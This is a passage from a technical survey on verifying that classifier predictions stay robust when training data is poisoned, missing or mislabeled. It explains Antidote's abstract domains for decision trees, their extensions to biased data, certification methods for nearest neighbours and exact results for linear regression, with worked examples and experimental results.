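| Interval analysis | [1.5, 4.5] | [−0.75, 3.75] |

After two steps the weight is always 0.75·y, so its true range is [0.75, 2.25]. The interval is three times as wide. The weight could reach the interval's upper limit of 3.75 only if the label were 1 in the first step and 3 in the second.

Zonotopes can prevent this. With y = 2 + e, the weight is 3 + 1.5·e after one step and 1.5 + 0.75·e after two, which gives exactly [0.75, 2.25]. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to linear regression, using the noise terms that describe the uncertain data in the weights as well. The method stays exact only if it keeps all the products of uncertain values. If the example also has an uncertain feature x, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by an expression containing x². The weight then depends on x after the first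 step, on x³ after the second and on x⁵ after the third. With many uncertain values, the description grows exponentially with the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore simplify it after each step by replacing the products with new noise terms and merging some of the terms, but they keep track of the part of the weights that shares its noise terms with the data.

In MIBP-Cert, Lorenz and colleagues encode each training step exactly, as an optimisation problem. They could combine all the steps into a single problem, which would force each example to keep the same value throughout training, but solving it would take far too much computation. Instead, they keep only a lower and an upper limit for each weight after each step, and the training data can take any allowed value again in the next one. In the example above, this would still give [−0.75, 3.75], because the label can change between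 steps.

The same problem affects budgets. Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker act on each batch independently. With ten batches and a budget of five, their analysis covers five altered examples in every batch, or fifty in all, and possibly a different fifty in the next round. Yet the guarantee for the whole training set holds for only five altered examples, because a real attacker might put all five into the same batch. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains that the parameter bounds at any step already include the worst that earlier batches could do, and that the current batch's worst effect is added to this.

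A similar loss occurs even within one batch, because the analysis treats each weight separately. Suppose a batch has three examples, one of which may be missing, and the learner averages the gradients of those that remain.

| Example | Gradient for weight a | Gradient for weight b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

With all three examples, the average gradients for a and b are 2 and 2. They are 1 and 3 without example 1, 3 and 1 without example 2, and 2 and 2 without example 3, so they always add up to 4. Separate intervals give [1, 3] for each weight, which allows any total from 2 to 6. A total of 6 would require removing only example 2 when computing the gradient for a, but only example 1 when computing the gradient for b. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the worst examples for one weight are unlikely to be the worst for all the others. They accept the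 looser bounds because the calculation is fast enough to run inside the training loop.

Antidote's analysis of decision trees also includes cases that cannot occur. A decision-tree learner scores a question by adding up a measure of how mixed the labels are on each side of the split. Antidote computes an interval for each side and allows the full number of removals on both, so when two removals are permitted, its score covers cases with four examples missing, two from each side.

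### When a training set is one long vector

The remark about sets of training sets is true of the changes that Drews and colleagues study, but not of every change to training data. Suppose nobody adds or removes examples, and each feature of each example may vary within its own limits. Each example then keeps its position in the training set, so we can write the whole set as a single vector. A hundred digit images with 784 pixels each make a vector of 78,400 numbers, plus a hundred labels. A box around this vector describes the allowed variants exactly, just as a box around one image does at test time.

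This case needs no new abstract domain. FullCert uses an ordinary box for the training set, and Zhu and colleagues apply zonotopes, which were already common in test-time verification, to training. However, a budget can make these domains a poor fit even when the number of examples stays the same.

| Allowed change | What the smallest box contains |
|---|---|
| Every example's features may move by up to ε | Exactly the allowed variants |
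| Up to n examples' features may move by up to ε | Variants in which all the examples move |
| Up to n labels may flip | Every combination of labels |
| Up to n examples may be missing | Every subset of T |
| Up to n new examples with any features | n extra places, each open to every possible example |

The first row covers the thermometer that is accurate to half a degree, since every reading may be off. The second covers an attacker who can alter only a few readings, although the box does not limit how many readings change.

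A method can also reintroduce the budget at a later stage. Sosnin and colleagues compute a separate interval for each example's gradient, with and without an alteration, then include only the n largest effects when adding up a batch. MIBP-Cert can encode a budget directly because its descriptions are equations and inequalities, but it supports a limit on the number of altered examples only if the whole training set forms a single batch.

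The other three difficulties remain even when a box describes the possible training sets exactly. FullCert has such an exact description, but its experiments on images of ones and sevens allow each pixel to change by only 0.0001. Lorenz and colleagues attribute such small limits mainly to the over-approximations that build up during training.

For some learners these difficulties disappear as well. Suppose a learner fits a line y = w·x by least squares to three examples with x = 1, 2 and 3 and labels y₁, y₂ and y₃. The best weight has a closed formula:

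w = (y₁ + 2·y₂ + 3·y₃)/14.

The prediction for x = 14 is therefore y₁ + 2·y₂ + 3·y₃. If only the labels are uncertain, training reduces to one weighted sum with known coefficients. The sum has no loops or choices, each label appears only once, and one can analyze the prediction directly without representing a set of models. A budget on how many labels may be wrong is also easy to handle. If one label may be off by up to 1, the prediction moves by at most 3. If two labels may each be off by up to 1, it moves by at most 3 + 2 = 5.

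*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) gives an algorithm for finding the range of predictions a linear regression model could make if up to k training labels changed. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) also uses linear regression's closed-form solution to solve the case of label errors exactly, but adds that exact solutions are currently impractical even for decision trees. For linear regression with label errors, robustness to changed training data is easier to verify than a typical neural network's robustness to changed inputs.

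The advantage depends on the features staying fixed. The 14 in the formula is 1² + 2² + 3², the sum of the squared features, so if the features are uncertain, the formula divides one uncertain expression by another. Zhu and colleagues found that with more features these fractions become too large to compute with, so they analyse gradient descent instead.

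## How can a decision tree be trained on every altered training set at once?

Antidote, the verifier by Drews and colleagues, runs a decision-tree learner once on the description from the previous section, which consists of the training set and the number of examples that may be missing from it. If the run yields only one possible label for x, the prediction is robust at training time.

### A training set and a number

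Antidote's perturbed set is

Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n},

where T \ T′ means the examples in T that are not in T′. It contains every subset of T that lacks at most n examples. As explained in the first section, the removals stand for an attacker's insertions.

Antidote represents this set as ⟨T, n⟩, with the concretisation γ(⟨T, n⟩) = Δₙ(T). At the start, this description is exact and hardly larger than T. For the 13,007 images of ones and sevens in the experiments below, ⟨T, 50⟩ stands for about 10^141 training sets. The set and the number in the pair change during the analysis, but the form stays the same.

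One description is below another in the domain's order, written ⊑, if the second covers everything that the first covers:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ exactly when T₁ ⊆ T₂ and n₁ + |T₂ \ T₁| ≤ n₂.

To get from T₂ to a training set covered by ⟨T₁, n₁⟩, one first removes the examples that are not in T₁ and then up to n₁ more. The budget n₂ must be large enough for both removals.

The join follows from the same count. It takes the union of the two training sets and a budget large enough to get back to everything that either description covers:

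⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁)⟩.

In the paper's example, the join of the descriptions ⟨{x₁, x₂}, 2⟩ and ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 2⟩ is ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₃}, 3⟩. The budget rises from 2 to 3 because the first description covers the empty training set, and emptying a set of three examples takes three removals. This join loses no precision, since the two descriptions together already cover all eight subsets of the three examples. Joins of less similar training sets can be much less precise, as a later example shows.

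### Learning only the path of x

The learner that Antidote analyses builds only x's path through the tree. Given a training set, an input x and a maximum depth d, the learner repeats these steps up to d times:

1. If all the remaining examples have the same label, stop.
2. Otherwise, score every question that divides the remaining examples into two non-empty groups, and choose the one with the lowest score. If there is no such question, stop.
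3. Keep only the examples that give the same answer to this question as x.

It then returns the most common label among the remaining examples. An ordinary learner would continue with both groups in step 3. Dropping the other group doesn't affect the label of x, because the questions on x's path depend only on the examples that took the same path.

The score measures how mixed the labels are after the split. If p₁, …, p_k are the shares of the k labels in a group, the group's Gini impurity is

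p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_k(1 − p_k).

A group's impurity is 0 when all its labels agree. The score of a question is the sum, over its two groups, of impurity times size. If the two labels are white and black, a group with w white and b black points adds 2wb/(w + b) to the score.

Drews and colleagues illustrate the learner with 13 points on a line:

| Values | Label |
|---|---|
| 0, 4, 11, 12, 13, 14 | black |
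| 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 | white |

The tree may use only one question, which must have the form x ≤ c. The question x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right, so its score is 2·7·2/9 + 0, or about 3.1. The learner chooses x ≤ 10 because every other question scores higher. For example, x ≤ 11 scores 4.2 and x ≤ 9 scores 4.6. An input of 5 goes left, where seven of the nine points are white, and gets the label "white". An input of 18 goes right and gets the label "black".

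### The learner's steps on descriptions

Antidote's version of the learner tracks a description ⟨T, n⟩ of the examples that may have reached the current stage and a set Ψ of the questions that the learner may have just chosen. Ψ needs no approximation because Antidote lists the questions.

**Filtering.** For a single question φ, let T↓φ be the examples in T for which the answer is yes. The abstract filter is

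⟨T, n⟩↓φ = ⟨T↓φ, min(n, |T↓φ|)⟩.

The budget stays the same unless fewer than n examples remain, because all the missing examples may have been on the side of the split that x falls on. This step is exact. With n = 2, the 13 points have 92 variants (78 with two points missing, 13 with one missing, and the full set), and these leave 46 different groups on the left of x ≤ 10. The description ⟨nine points, 2⟩ covers exactly those 46 groups.

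If Ψ contains several questions, Antidote filters by each one separately, keeping the side on which x falls, and joins the results.

A constant budget is a drawback in deep trees because it becomes a larger share of the remaining examples as each question splits the data. For the ones and sevens, 64 missing examples are about 0.5 percent of the training set. If three questions each halve the data, roughly 1,600 examples remain, and 64 is about 4 percent of them.

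**Label shares.** Suppose cᵢ of the examples in T have label i. At most n of them can be missing, so their number lies between max(0, cᵢ − n) and cᵢ, while the total lies between |T| − n and |T|. Dividing one interval by the other gives the share of label i:

[max(0, cᵢ − n), cᵢ] / [|T| − n, |T|].

If the budget is as large as the training set, the total could be 0, and Antidote uses [0, 1] for every share.

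This division ignores how the two numbers depend on each other, but Drews and colleagues also give an optimal transformer that needs little more computation. It assigns 1 to every example with label i and 0 to every other example, so the share is the average of these values. The smallest possible average is that of the |T| − n lowest values, and the largest is that of the |T| − n highest. Antidote's implementation uses this transformer for the shares and plain interval arithmetic for everything else.

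The difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose three of the ten files from the first section, seven harmless and three malware, are missing. In the worst case, four harmless files and three pieces of malware remain, so most of the remaining files are still harmless. Plain division gives a lower limit of 4/10 for the harmless share and an upper limit of 3/7 for the malware share. Since 3/7 is larger, the proof fails. The optimal transformer gives a lower limit of 4/7 for the harmless share and the same upper limit of 3/7 for the malware share, so the proof succeeds.

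**Impurity and score.** For each side of the question, Antidote puts the intervals for the shares into the Gini formula and multiplies the resulting impurity by the interval for the group's size, [|T| − n, |T|]. It then adds the two products to get the score. The impurity interval is too wide because the formula uses each share twice. For the nine points to the left of x ≤ 10, with two removals, the optimal intervals for the shares are [5/7, 1] for white and [0, 2/7] for black. These give an impurity of [0, 4/7], although the true maximum is 20/49, or about 0.41. Multiplying by the size, [7, 9], gives a score of up to 5.14 for this side. The true maximum is 3.11, which occurs when no point is missing.

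**Choosing a question.** Each question now has an interval of possible scores. Antidote finds the lowest upper limit and keeps every question whose lower limit does not exceed it, which also covers ties. For example, if a third question with a score in [4.5, 7] joins the two from the previous section, with scores in [2, 4] and [3, 5], the lowest upper limit is 4. On every variant of the training set, the first question scores at most 4 and the third at least 4.5, so the learner never picks the third, and Antidote keeps only the other two.

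The learner ignores questions that put all the examples on one side, and a question may do this for some variants but not others. With two removals from the 13 points, for example, x ≤ 12 is useless if 13 and 14 are both missing. A low score for such a question is irrelevant to the variants in which the learner can't use it. Antidote therefore takes the lowest upper limit only from questions that divide every variant, but it keeps any question that divides at least one variant and has a small enough lower limit. If no question divides every variant, Antidote keeps every question that divides at least one, along with the possibility that the learner stops.

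The learner stops when all the labels agree, which may happen on only some variants. For each label, Antidote counts the examples with other labels. If there are at most n of them, removing them all leaves a variant where the learner stops. Antidote describes the variants that stop with that label by dropping the other examples and reducing n by their number. In the group of seven white and two black points, with n = 2, the learner may stop with ⟨seven white points, 0⟩. It can't stop with only black points, because that would take seven removals. For the variants that continue, Antidote keeps the original description. This is sound but slightly imprecise, because the description still includes the variants that should have stopped.

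**The final test.** After at most d rounds, Antidote has a description of every group of examples that could be left at the end of x's path. It calculates an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for the share of each label and looks for one that dominates the others:

lᵢ > uⱼ for every other label j.

If such a label i exists, it is the most common one in every possible group, so the prediction is robust. Drews and colleagues prove that each transformer is sound. The final description therefore covers the result of training on any member of Δₙ(T).

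### Two removals from thirteen points

Suppose the input is 5, the budget is n = 2 and, as in the paper's filtering example, the learner splits on x ≤ 10. Filtering leaves ⟨seven white and two black points, 2⟩. This gives the following shares.

| | White share | Black share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interval division | [5/9, 1] | [0, 2/7] |
| Optimal transformer | [5/7, 1] | [0, 2/7] |

White's proportion reaches its upper limit of 1 when the black points 0 and 4 are missing, and its true lower limit of 5/7 when any two white points are missing. Plain division gives a lower limit of 5/9, as in the first section, because it divides five white points by a total of nine. That is too low, but it is still above black's upper limit of 2/7. White dominates in both rows, which proves that the label is white for all 92 training sets.

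The assumption about the question is true because, as Drews and colleagues point out, x ≤ 10 remains a best choice whichever two points are missing. But Antidote's interval scores are too wide to establish this. The table shows the scores for five of the twelve possible questions, calculated with the optimal transformer for the shares and the published formulas for the rest of the calculation.

| Question | Score on the full set | Interval with two removals |
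|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 3.11 | [0, 5.14] |
| x ≤ 11 | 4.20 | [1.25, 6.56] |
| x ≤ 9 | 4.60 | [0, 8.67] |
| x ≤ 0 | 5.83 | [3.00, 10.40] |
| x ≤ 4 | 6.40 | [1.33, 13.78] |

The lowest upper limit is 5.14, and no question has a lower limit above 3, so all twelve questions remain. One of them is x ≤ 4, which sends the input 5 to the right, into a group of four white and four black points where neither label dominates. Without the assumption, these formulas can't prove that the prediction is robust, although it is.

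The example is too small, since two points are 15 percent of the data. With 100 examples at each of the 13 positions and still two removals, the interval for x ≤ 10 is about [308, 313], while the next-best question, x ≤ 11, scores at least 416, so only x ≤ 10 remains a candidate. The white share on the left is at least 698/898, or 78 percent, and the proof succeeds without any assumption. Antidote works best when one question is clearly better than the rest and the number of allowed removals is small relative to the data at every stage.

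### The cost of joins

When several questions survive, their filtered groups may have little in common, and a join then has to cover many training sets that cannot occur. In an example by Drews and colleagues, the nine points from 0 to 10 have reached the second stage with a budget of 1, the input is 4, and the surviving questions are x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4. (They choose these two for illustration, without deriving them from scores.) The input answers no to the first question and yes to the second, so the possible groups are

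⟨{4, 7, 8, 9, 10}, 1⟩ and ⟨{0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, 1⟩.

Each group covers six training sets, which makes twelve in all. The two groups share only the point 4, and their union is the full set of nine points. Getting back to either group takes four removals on top of the one already allowed, so the join is ⟨all nine points, 5⟩. This raises the budget from 1 to 5, and the description now covers 382 training sets. The question also has not narrowed the data, since the analysis is back to the original nine points.

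To avoid this, Antidote has a second domain, the disjunctive domain, which keeps a list of descriptions instead of one. Its join concatenates the two lists without merging any descriptions. Every later step applies to each description separately, and a proof requires the same label to dominate in all of them.

Suppose two surviving questions lead to groups with no points in common, each with four white points and one black, and one point may be missing from either group. Taken separately, each group has at least three white points and at most one black, so its label is white. The join has eight white points and two black, and up to six points may be missing. If six white points are missing, two points of each color remain and the proof fails.

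The drawback of the disjunctive domain is that its list of descriptions can grow very long. If ten questions survive at every stage, one description becomes ten after the first question and 10,000 after the fourth. Some sources of error also remain. The score intervals are as wide as before, and for each surviving question, Antidote filters all of ⟨T, n⟩, including the variants on which the learner would have chosen a different question.

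### Thresholds that depend on the data

So far the list of questions has been fixed in advance. But for numerical features, removing an example can create a new threshold, as when removing the 4 between 3 and 7 created the threshold 5 in the earlier example. With up to n removals, a feature can have roughly (n + 1)·|T| thresholds.

Antidote treats a range of thresholds as one question, so it doesn't have to list them all. For each pair of neighbouring values a and b in the full training set, the symbolic question x ≤ [a, b) stands for every threshold from a up to, but not including, b. The new threshold 5 falls into [4, 7), which is already on the list. The number of questions therefore no longer grows with n.

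A symbolic question has three possible answers: yes if x is at most a, no if x is at least b, and "maybe" in between. The input 5 gets a "maybe" from x ≤ [4, 7) because the threshold could be 4.5 or 5.5, so Antidote has to follow both branches. Filtering also becomes less precise. Antidote filters by x ≤ a and by x ≤ b and joins the results, which increases the budget by the number of examples whose value is exactly b. That number may be large for greyscale images, because many examples can share the same brightness at a given pixel.

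### What Antidote proved

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote in 2020 on five data sets, with trees of depth 1 to 4. One data set describes iris flowers and two describe breast tumours. The other two contain the same images of handwritten ones and sevens, one with black-and-white pixels and the other with 256 levels of brightness.

| Data set | Training examples | Features | Accuracy at depth 1 | Accuracy at depth 4 |
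|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 4 | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Mammographic Masses | 664 | 5 | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer | 456 | 30 | 91.2% | 94.7% |
| MNIST-1-7-Binary | 13,007 | 784 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| MNIST-1-7-Real | 13,007 | 784 | 95.6% | 98.7% |

For each test example, they began with a budget of 1 and doubled it as long as the proofs succeeded. A run failed if no label dominated, if it used up the machine's 160 GB of memory, or if it took longer than an hour. For the digits, they drew 100 test images at random.

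In the main result, on the greyscale digits at depth 2, Antidote proved for 38 of the 100 images that the label would have been the same if up to 64 of the training examples had come from an attacker. That covers more than 10^174 training sets per image, and the proofs took about 800 seconds on average. A run counted as a success if Antidote found a proof with either domain. The result tempers the common view that decision trees are unstable. Small changes to the data can produce a different tree, but the different trees may still give a particular input the same label.

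The two domains differed most clearly on the black-and-white digits. At depth 3 with a budget of 64, the results were:

| | Single description | Disjunctive domain |
|---|---|---|
| Images proved robust | 15 | 52 |
| Average time | 0.7 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Memory | 150 MB | 1,650 MB |

Neither domain ran out of time here, and their transformers differ only in the join. Given enough time and memory, the disjunctive domain can prove everything the simpler one can. It proved the predictions robust for 37 more images, which the simpler domain missed because its joins merged groups that had little in common. The other 48 images remain undecided, since Antidote produces no counterexamples.

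The disjunctive domain becomes much slower as the tree gets deeper. With the same data and budget, its average time was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. When the budget rose to 128 at depth 4, it always timed out, while the simpler domain still proved one image robust. Drews and colleagues suggest that a future version could merge some of the descriptions on the list and keep others separate.

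Numerical features were an even greater obstacle. At depth 3, the disjunctive domain timed out on every greyscale digit, even with a budget of only 0.05 percent of the training set, about six examples. The black-and-white version has the same number of images and pixels, but only one possible question per pixel. The success with 64 examples at depth 2 therefore did not extend to trees one level deeper.

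However, a deeper tree isn't always harder to verify. On the iris data, Antidote could prove very little at depth 1, because one of the two leaves contained equal numbers of two species, so removing a single flower from the training set could change the leaf's prediction. At depth 2, a second split can separate the two species, and the predictions become more stable.

### Later work on trees

The paper's 2023 version in *Communications of the ACM* reports the same 38 proofs. The main successor is the verifier by Meyer and colleagues, which uses Antidote's disjunctive domain and extends the method to missing records and wrong labels. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) cites only these two lines of work on verifying decision trees against poisoning.

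Antidote's results at greater depths have led other researchers to look for different kinds of guarantees. In *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) interpret these results as showing that, at depth 4, four poisoned examples are often enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero. This accuracy measures what Antidote can prove, not how well attacks would work. The pattern also doesn't hold for every data set, since Antidote verified the digit at depth 4 with a budget of 128.

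Their alternative, PrivaTree, changes the learner. It adds controlled randomness to the choice of questions and labels, so that no single example has much influence on the tree. A parameter ε sets the limit on this influence, and smaller values mean more randomness. If an attacker adds or removes up to k examples, then

expected accuracy after the attack ≥ e^(−kε) × expected accuracy before it.

This bound holds for trees of any depth and doesn't require analyzing individual training sets, but the randomness makes the trees less accurate. On a data set of telescope measurements, an ordinary tree of depth 4 classified 78.1 percent of the test examples correctly. PrivaTree with ε = 0.01 reached 58.5 percent, with a guarantee of 52.9 percent if 0.1 percent of the training examples were poisoned and 20.1 percent if 1 percent were. Vos and colleagues also guarantee only the average accuracy over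 the whole test set and the learner's random choices, whereas Antidote's proofs apply to one particular prediction by an unmodified learner.

Attacks instead search for a changed training set that does harm. Timber, the attack by Calzavara and colleagues, flips labels one at a time and saves work by retraining only the part of the tree that a flip affects. Two existing defences reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In its current form, Timber could not settle the cases Antidote leaves undecided, because Timber flips labels rather than removing examples and aims to lower overall accuracy rather than change the prediction for a chosen input.

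## Which other changes to training data have been verified?

Antidote's description ⟨T, n⟩ fits the removal of up to n examples. Researchers have used other descriptions to verify predictions when records are missing from the training set or mislabeled, and when individual values are missing or imprecise. The precision of the results depends as much on the learner as on the change.

### Biased data and decision trees

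Meyer and colleagues extended Antidote to training sets that may be biased. Their verifier, Antidote-P, takes a bias model, which specifies how the collected data T may differ from the data that an unbiased process would have produced. Users write bias models in a small language with these basic changes:

| Change | Allowed variants | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| MISS(m) | T with up to m new records | A survey skipped low-income neighbourhoods |
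| FLIP(l) | T with up to l labels changed | Managers gave some women unfairly low ratings |
| FAKE(k) | T without up to k of its records | Someone entered fraudulent records |

FAKE(k) is the same as Antidote's perturbed set. Users can limit any change to a group, for instance by allowing only women's records to be missing, and they can combine changes. When changes are combined, Antidote-P adds records first, flips labels second and removes records last, because this order gives the largest set of variants. For example, if only women with a positive label may be missing and any woman's label may be wrong, a missing record can be added with a positive label and then flipped to negative, which the reverse order wouldn't allow.

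⟨T, n⟩ cannot describe missing records, because every dataset it stands for is a subset of T and so contains only known examples. A missing record is unknown, and if one of its features can be any real number, it could be any of infinitely many records. Meyer and colleagues therefore keep T together with the bias model and rework the learner's steps to run on this pair. This works because a tree learner uses only a record's label and the answers to the questions about it. Whatever its features are, a missing record adds 1 to the count of one label on one side of a split.

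If cᵢ of the examples in T have label i and up to m records are missing, the share of label i lies in

[cᵢ / (|T| + m), (cᵢ + m) / (|T| + m)].

At the lower limit, all m missing records have other labels, and at the upper limit they all have label i. For up to l wrong labels, the interval is

[(cᵢ − min(l, cᵢ)) / |T|, (cᵢ + min(l, |T| − cᵢ)) / |T|].

If the earlier training set of seven harmless files and three pieces of malware is missing up to two files, the harmless share of the full set lies in [7/12, 9/12] and the malware share in [3/12, 5/12]. "Harmless" is therefore the majority in every one of the infinitely many possible training sets. If two labels may be wrong instead, the intervals are [5/10, 9/10] and [1/10, 5/10]. These touch, so the proof fails, as it should, because flipping two labels can produce a tie.

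Filtering changed too. For wrong labels and fake records, Antidote-P filters T by the question φ and keeps the bias model. For missing records it also adds φ to the condition g that they must meet:

MISS(m, g) on T, filtered by φ, becomes MISS(m, g and φ) on T↓φ.

The analysis of each branch must exclude missing records that belong in the other. The limit m stays the same, like Antidote's budget. The group sizes used in the score lie in [|T|, |T| + m] for missing records and are exactly |T| for wrong labels. The remaining steps follow Antidote.

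The paper's running example has nine job applicants with test scores from 0 to 9 (nobody scored 4). The employer rejected those with scores of 0 to 3 and 8, and accepted the others. Suppose the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. Only two of the rejected applicants, with scores of 1 and 8, are Black, so there are three possible training sets. Among the questions about the score, "score ≤ 3" is the best in all three. A new applicant with a score of 7 joins the group above 3, where four of five were accepted. Correcting the label of the applicant with a score of 8 would raise that share to 1, so the prediction is "accept" for all three training sets.

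The next table gives the percentage of test predictions that Antidote-P proved robust. COMPAS is a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The trees have depth 1 for COMPAS and Drug Consumption, and depth 2 for Adult Income.

| Change, as a share of the training set | Drug Consumption | COMPAS | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records, 0.1% | 94.5 | 81.9 | 86.9 |
| Missing records, 0.4% | 94.5 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
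| Missing records, 1% | 85.1 | 9.2 | out of memory |
| Wrong labels, 0.1% | 94.5 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Wrong labels, 0.4% | 92.1 | 20.6 | 34.8 |
| Wrong labels, 1% | 7.1 | 3.0 | out of memory |

Meyer and colleagues attribute the low rates for COMPAS to the data, because even the best first question separates its labels poorly. Narrowing the bias model raises the rates. On Adult Income, the rate at 0.4 percent rose from 34.8 to 71.0 percent when only women labeled negative could have a wrong label.

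The rates also differed between groups of people. With 0.4 percent wrong labels on COMPAS, Antidote-P proved 50.4 percent of the predictions for White women robust, 38.8 percent for White men and none for Black people. An incomplete method could produce such a gap by being less precise for one group. Meyer and colleagues checked this by altering the training data at random and looking for changed predictions. They found more for Black people, which suggests that the gap is at least partly real. Its size depends heavily on the bias model, as two models of unequal policing show. The gap nearly disappeared when the only possible errors were wrong negative labels for White people, but it was wide at higher budgets when the only possible errors were wrong positive labels for Black people.

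### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the K training examples most similar to x and returns their most common label. Training consists of storing the training set T and choosing K, typically by cross-validation. The learner divides T into groups, predicts the labels in each group from the other groups using many values of K, and keeps the value with the fewest errors.

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) uses the same perturbed set as Antidote and notes that poisoning can change which examples are closest to x or change K. For example, if two of the three nearest files are harmless but three of the five nearest are malware, a poisoned file far from x can flip the prediction by shifting K from 3 to 5. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022)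 had shown that the majority vote alone provides a guarantee, but its method takes K as given. An earlier method, from *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022), covers both effects but cannot show that a prediction is fragile.

The 2023 method starts with a quick check that records only how many examples of each label are missing, not which ones. If up to n examples are missing, the K nearest of those that remain all come from the original K + n nearest. The most damaging removal takes n examples with the winning label, so the check tests that removal for every K the learner might use. If the same label wins for every K even after these removals, the prediction is robust and no cross-validation is necessary.

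Suppose K can be 1 or 3, two files may be missing, and the five files nearest to x are four harmless ones followed by a piece of malware. For K = 1, the three nearest files are all harmless, so the nearest file is still harmless after any two removals. For K = 3, even removing two harmless files from the five nearest leaves two harmless files and one piece of malware, so "harmless" wins in both cases. If the malware were the second-nearest file, the check would fail for K = 1, since removing the nearest file would put the malware first. But the prediction would change only if the learner still chose K = 1 without that file, which can't be determined from the label counts.

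For such cases, Li and colleagues search for a violation. For each K, they find the smallest number of nearby examples whose removal could change the vote. Any violation for that K must remove at least this many of the K + n nearest examples, so they skip removals that take fewer. A binary search finds this number in about 8 checks instead of 180 when n = 180. They then test each remaining removal by repeating the cross-validation, recomputing only the predictions it could affect. A removal that changes the predicted label is a counterexample. If they test every remaining removal without finding one, the prediction is robust. If time runs out first, it stays undecided.

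On the iris data, with 135 training examples and n = 2, this method agreed with full enumeration on all 15 test flowers: 14 predictions were robust and one was not. It took 5 seconds per flower, against 3,086 for enumeration. With n = 3, enumeration left 14 of the flowers undecided after two hours each, while the new method decided 14 of the 15 in two minutes each on average. It also handled much larger training sets:

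| Data set | Training examples | n | Robust | Not robust | Undecided | Undecided by the 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |

Nearly all the predictions that the 2022 method could not prove robust turned out to be fragile, so abstraction lost very little precision here. A vote requires only one comparison of counts, whereas a tree learner computes scores from uncertain counts and then uses those uncertain scores to choose a question.

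### Certain predictions over possible worlds

Database researchers had long treated a table with missing values as a set of possible worlds, which are the complete tables that result from each way of filling the gaps. An answer to a query is certain if it appears in every possible world. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to learning, where a prediction is certain if the models trained on all possible worlds agree on it. This is training-time robustness with the possible worlds as Δ(T), except that there is no complete T to start from.

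They assume that the labels are known and that each incomplete record has a finite list of candidate versions. With N records and M candidates for each, there are M^N worlds, but for a nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed K and two labels, checking a prediction requires only two of them. The first uses the candidate closest to x for every piece of malware and the candidate farthest from x for every harmless file. This world favours "malware" the most, so if it predicts "harmless", every world does. The second world reverses these choices and shows whether any world predicts "harmless". The amount of computation grows only in proportion to N·M.

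For example, suppose K = 1 and each of three files has a gap with two possible values.

| File | Label | Possible distances from x |
|---|---|---|
| A | malware | 2 or 6 |
| B | malware | 4 or 5 |
| C | harmless | 1 or 3 |

In the extreme world for "malware", the distances are 2, 4 and 3. A is the nearest file, so "harmless" is not certain. If A's smaller distance were 3.5 instead of 2, C would be the nearest file in the extreme world and therefore in all eight worlds.

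This check is exact, with no loss from abstraction, because each gap affects the distance of just one file, and all the files can be in their worst position at once. They could not all be with a budget, or with a learner that combines the files in more complicated ways. If nothing is known about the learner, Karlaš and colleagues see no alternative to training it on every world.

They also count how many worlds support each label, without visiting every world. In the table, six worlds give "harmless" and two give "malware". A data-cleaning method, CPClean, uses these counts to pick which records a person should complete next. Once every prediction on a separate validation set is certain, further cleaning cannot change those predictions, so it can stop. On one data set, this happened after simulated human cleaners had cleaned 15 percent of the examples, and test accuracy was the same as with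 fully correct data. On another, it took 93 percent. The guarantee requires the true value to be among the candidates, and the experiments allowed only five candidates for each missing value.

### Linear models with wrong labels

Linear regression with wrong labels also has an exact solution because, as in the earlier example with three points, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels:

L(T)(x) = z₁·y₁ + z₂·y₂ + … + z_N·y_N, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

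X is the table of training features, with one row per example, and the superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The numbers in z do not depend on the labels. The prediction is a number, so robustness here means it changes by at most some tolerance ε.

*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* uses this formula to find the worst case directly. The method calculates how far the allowed error in each label could raise the prediction, then changes the k labels with the largest effects. A second pass finds how far the prediction could fall. In the paper's example, z = (−1, 2) and the labels are 3 and 4, so the prediction is −3 + 8 = 5. If one label may be off by up to 1, changing the first can move the prediction by up to 1, and changing the second by up to 2. The exact range is [3, 7], so the prediction is robust for ε = 3. If the prediction were not robust, the changed labels would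 be a counterexample.

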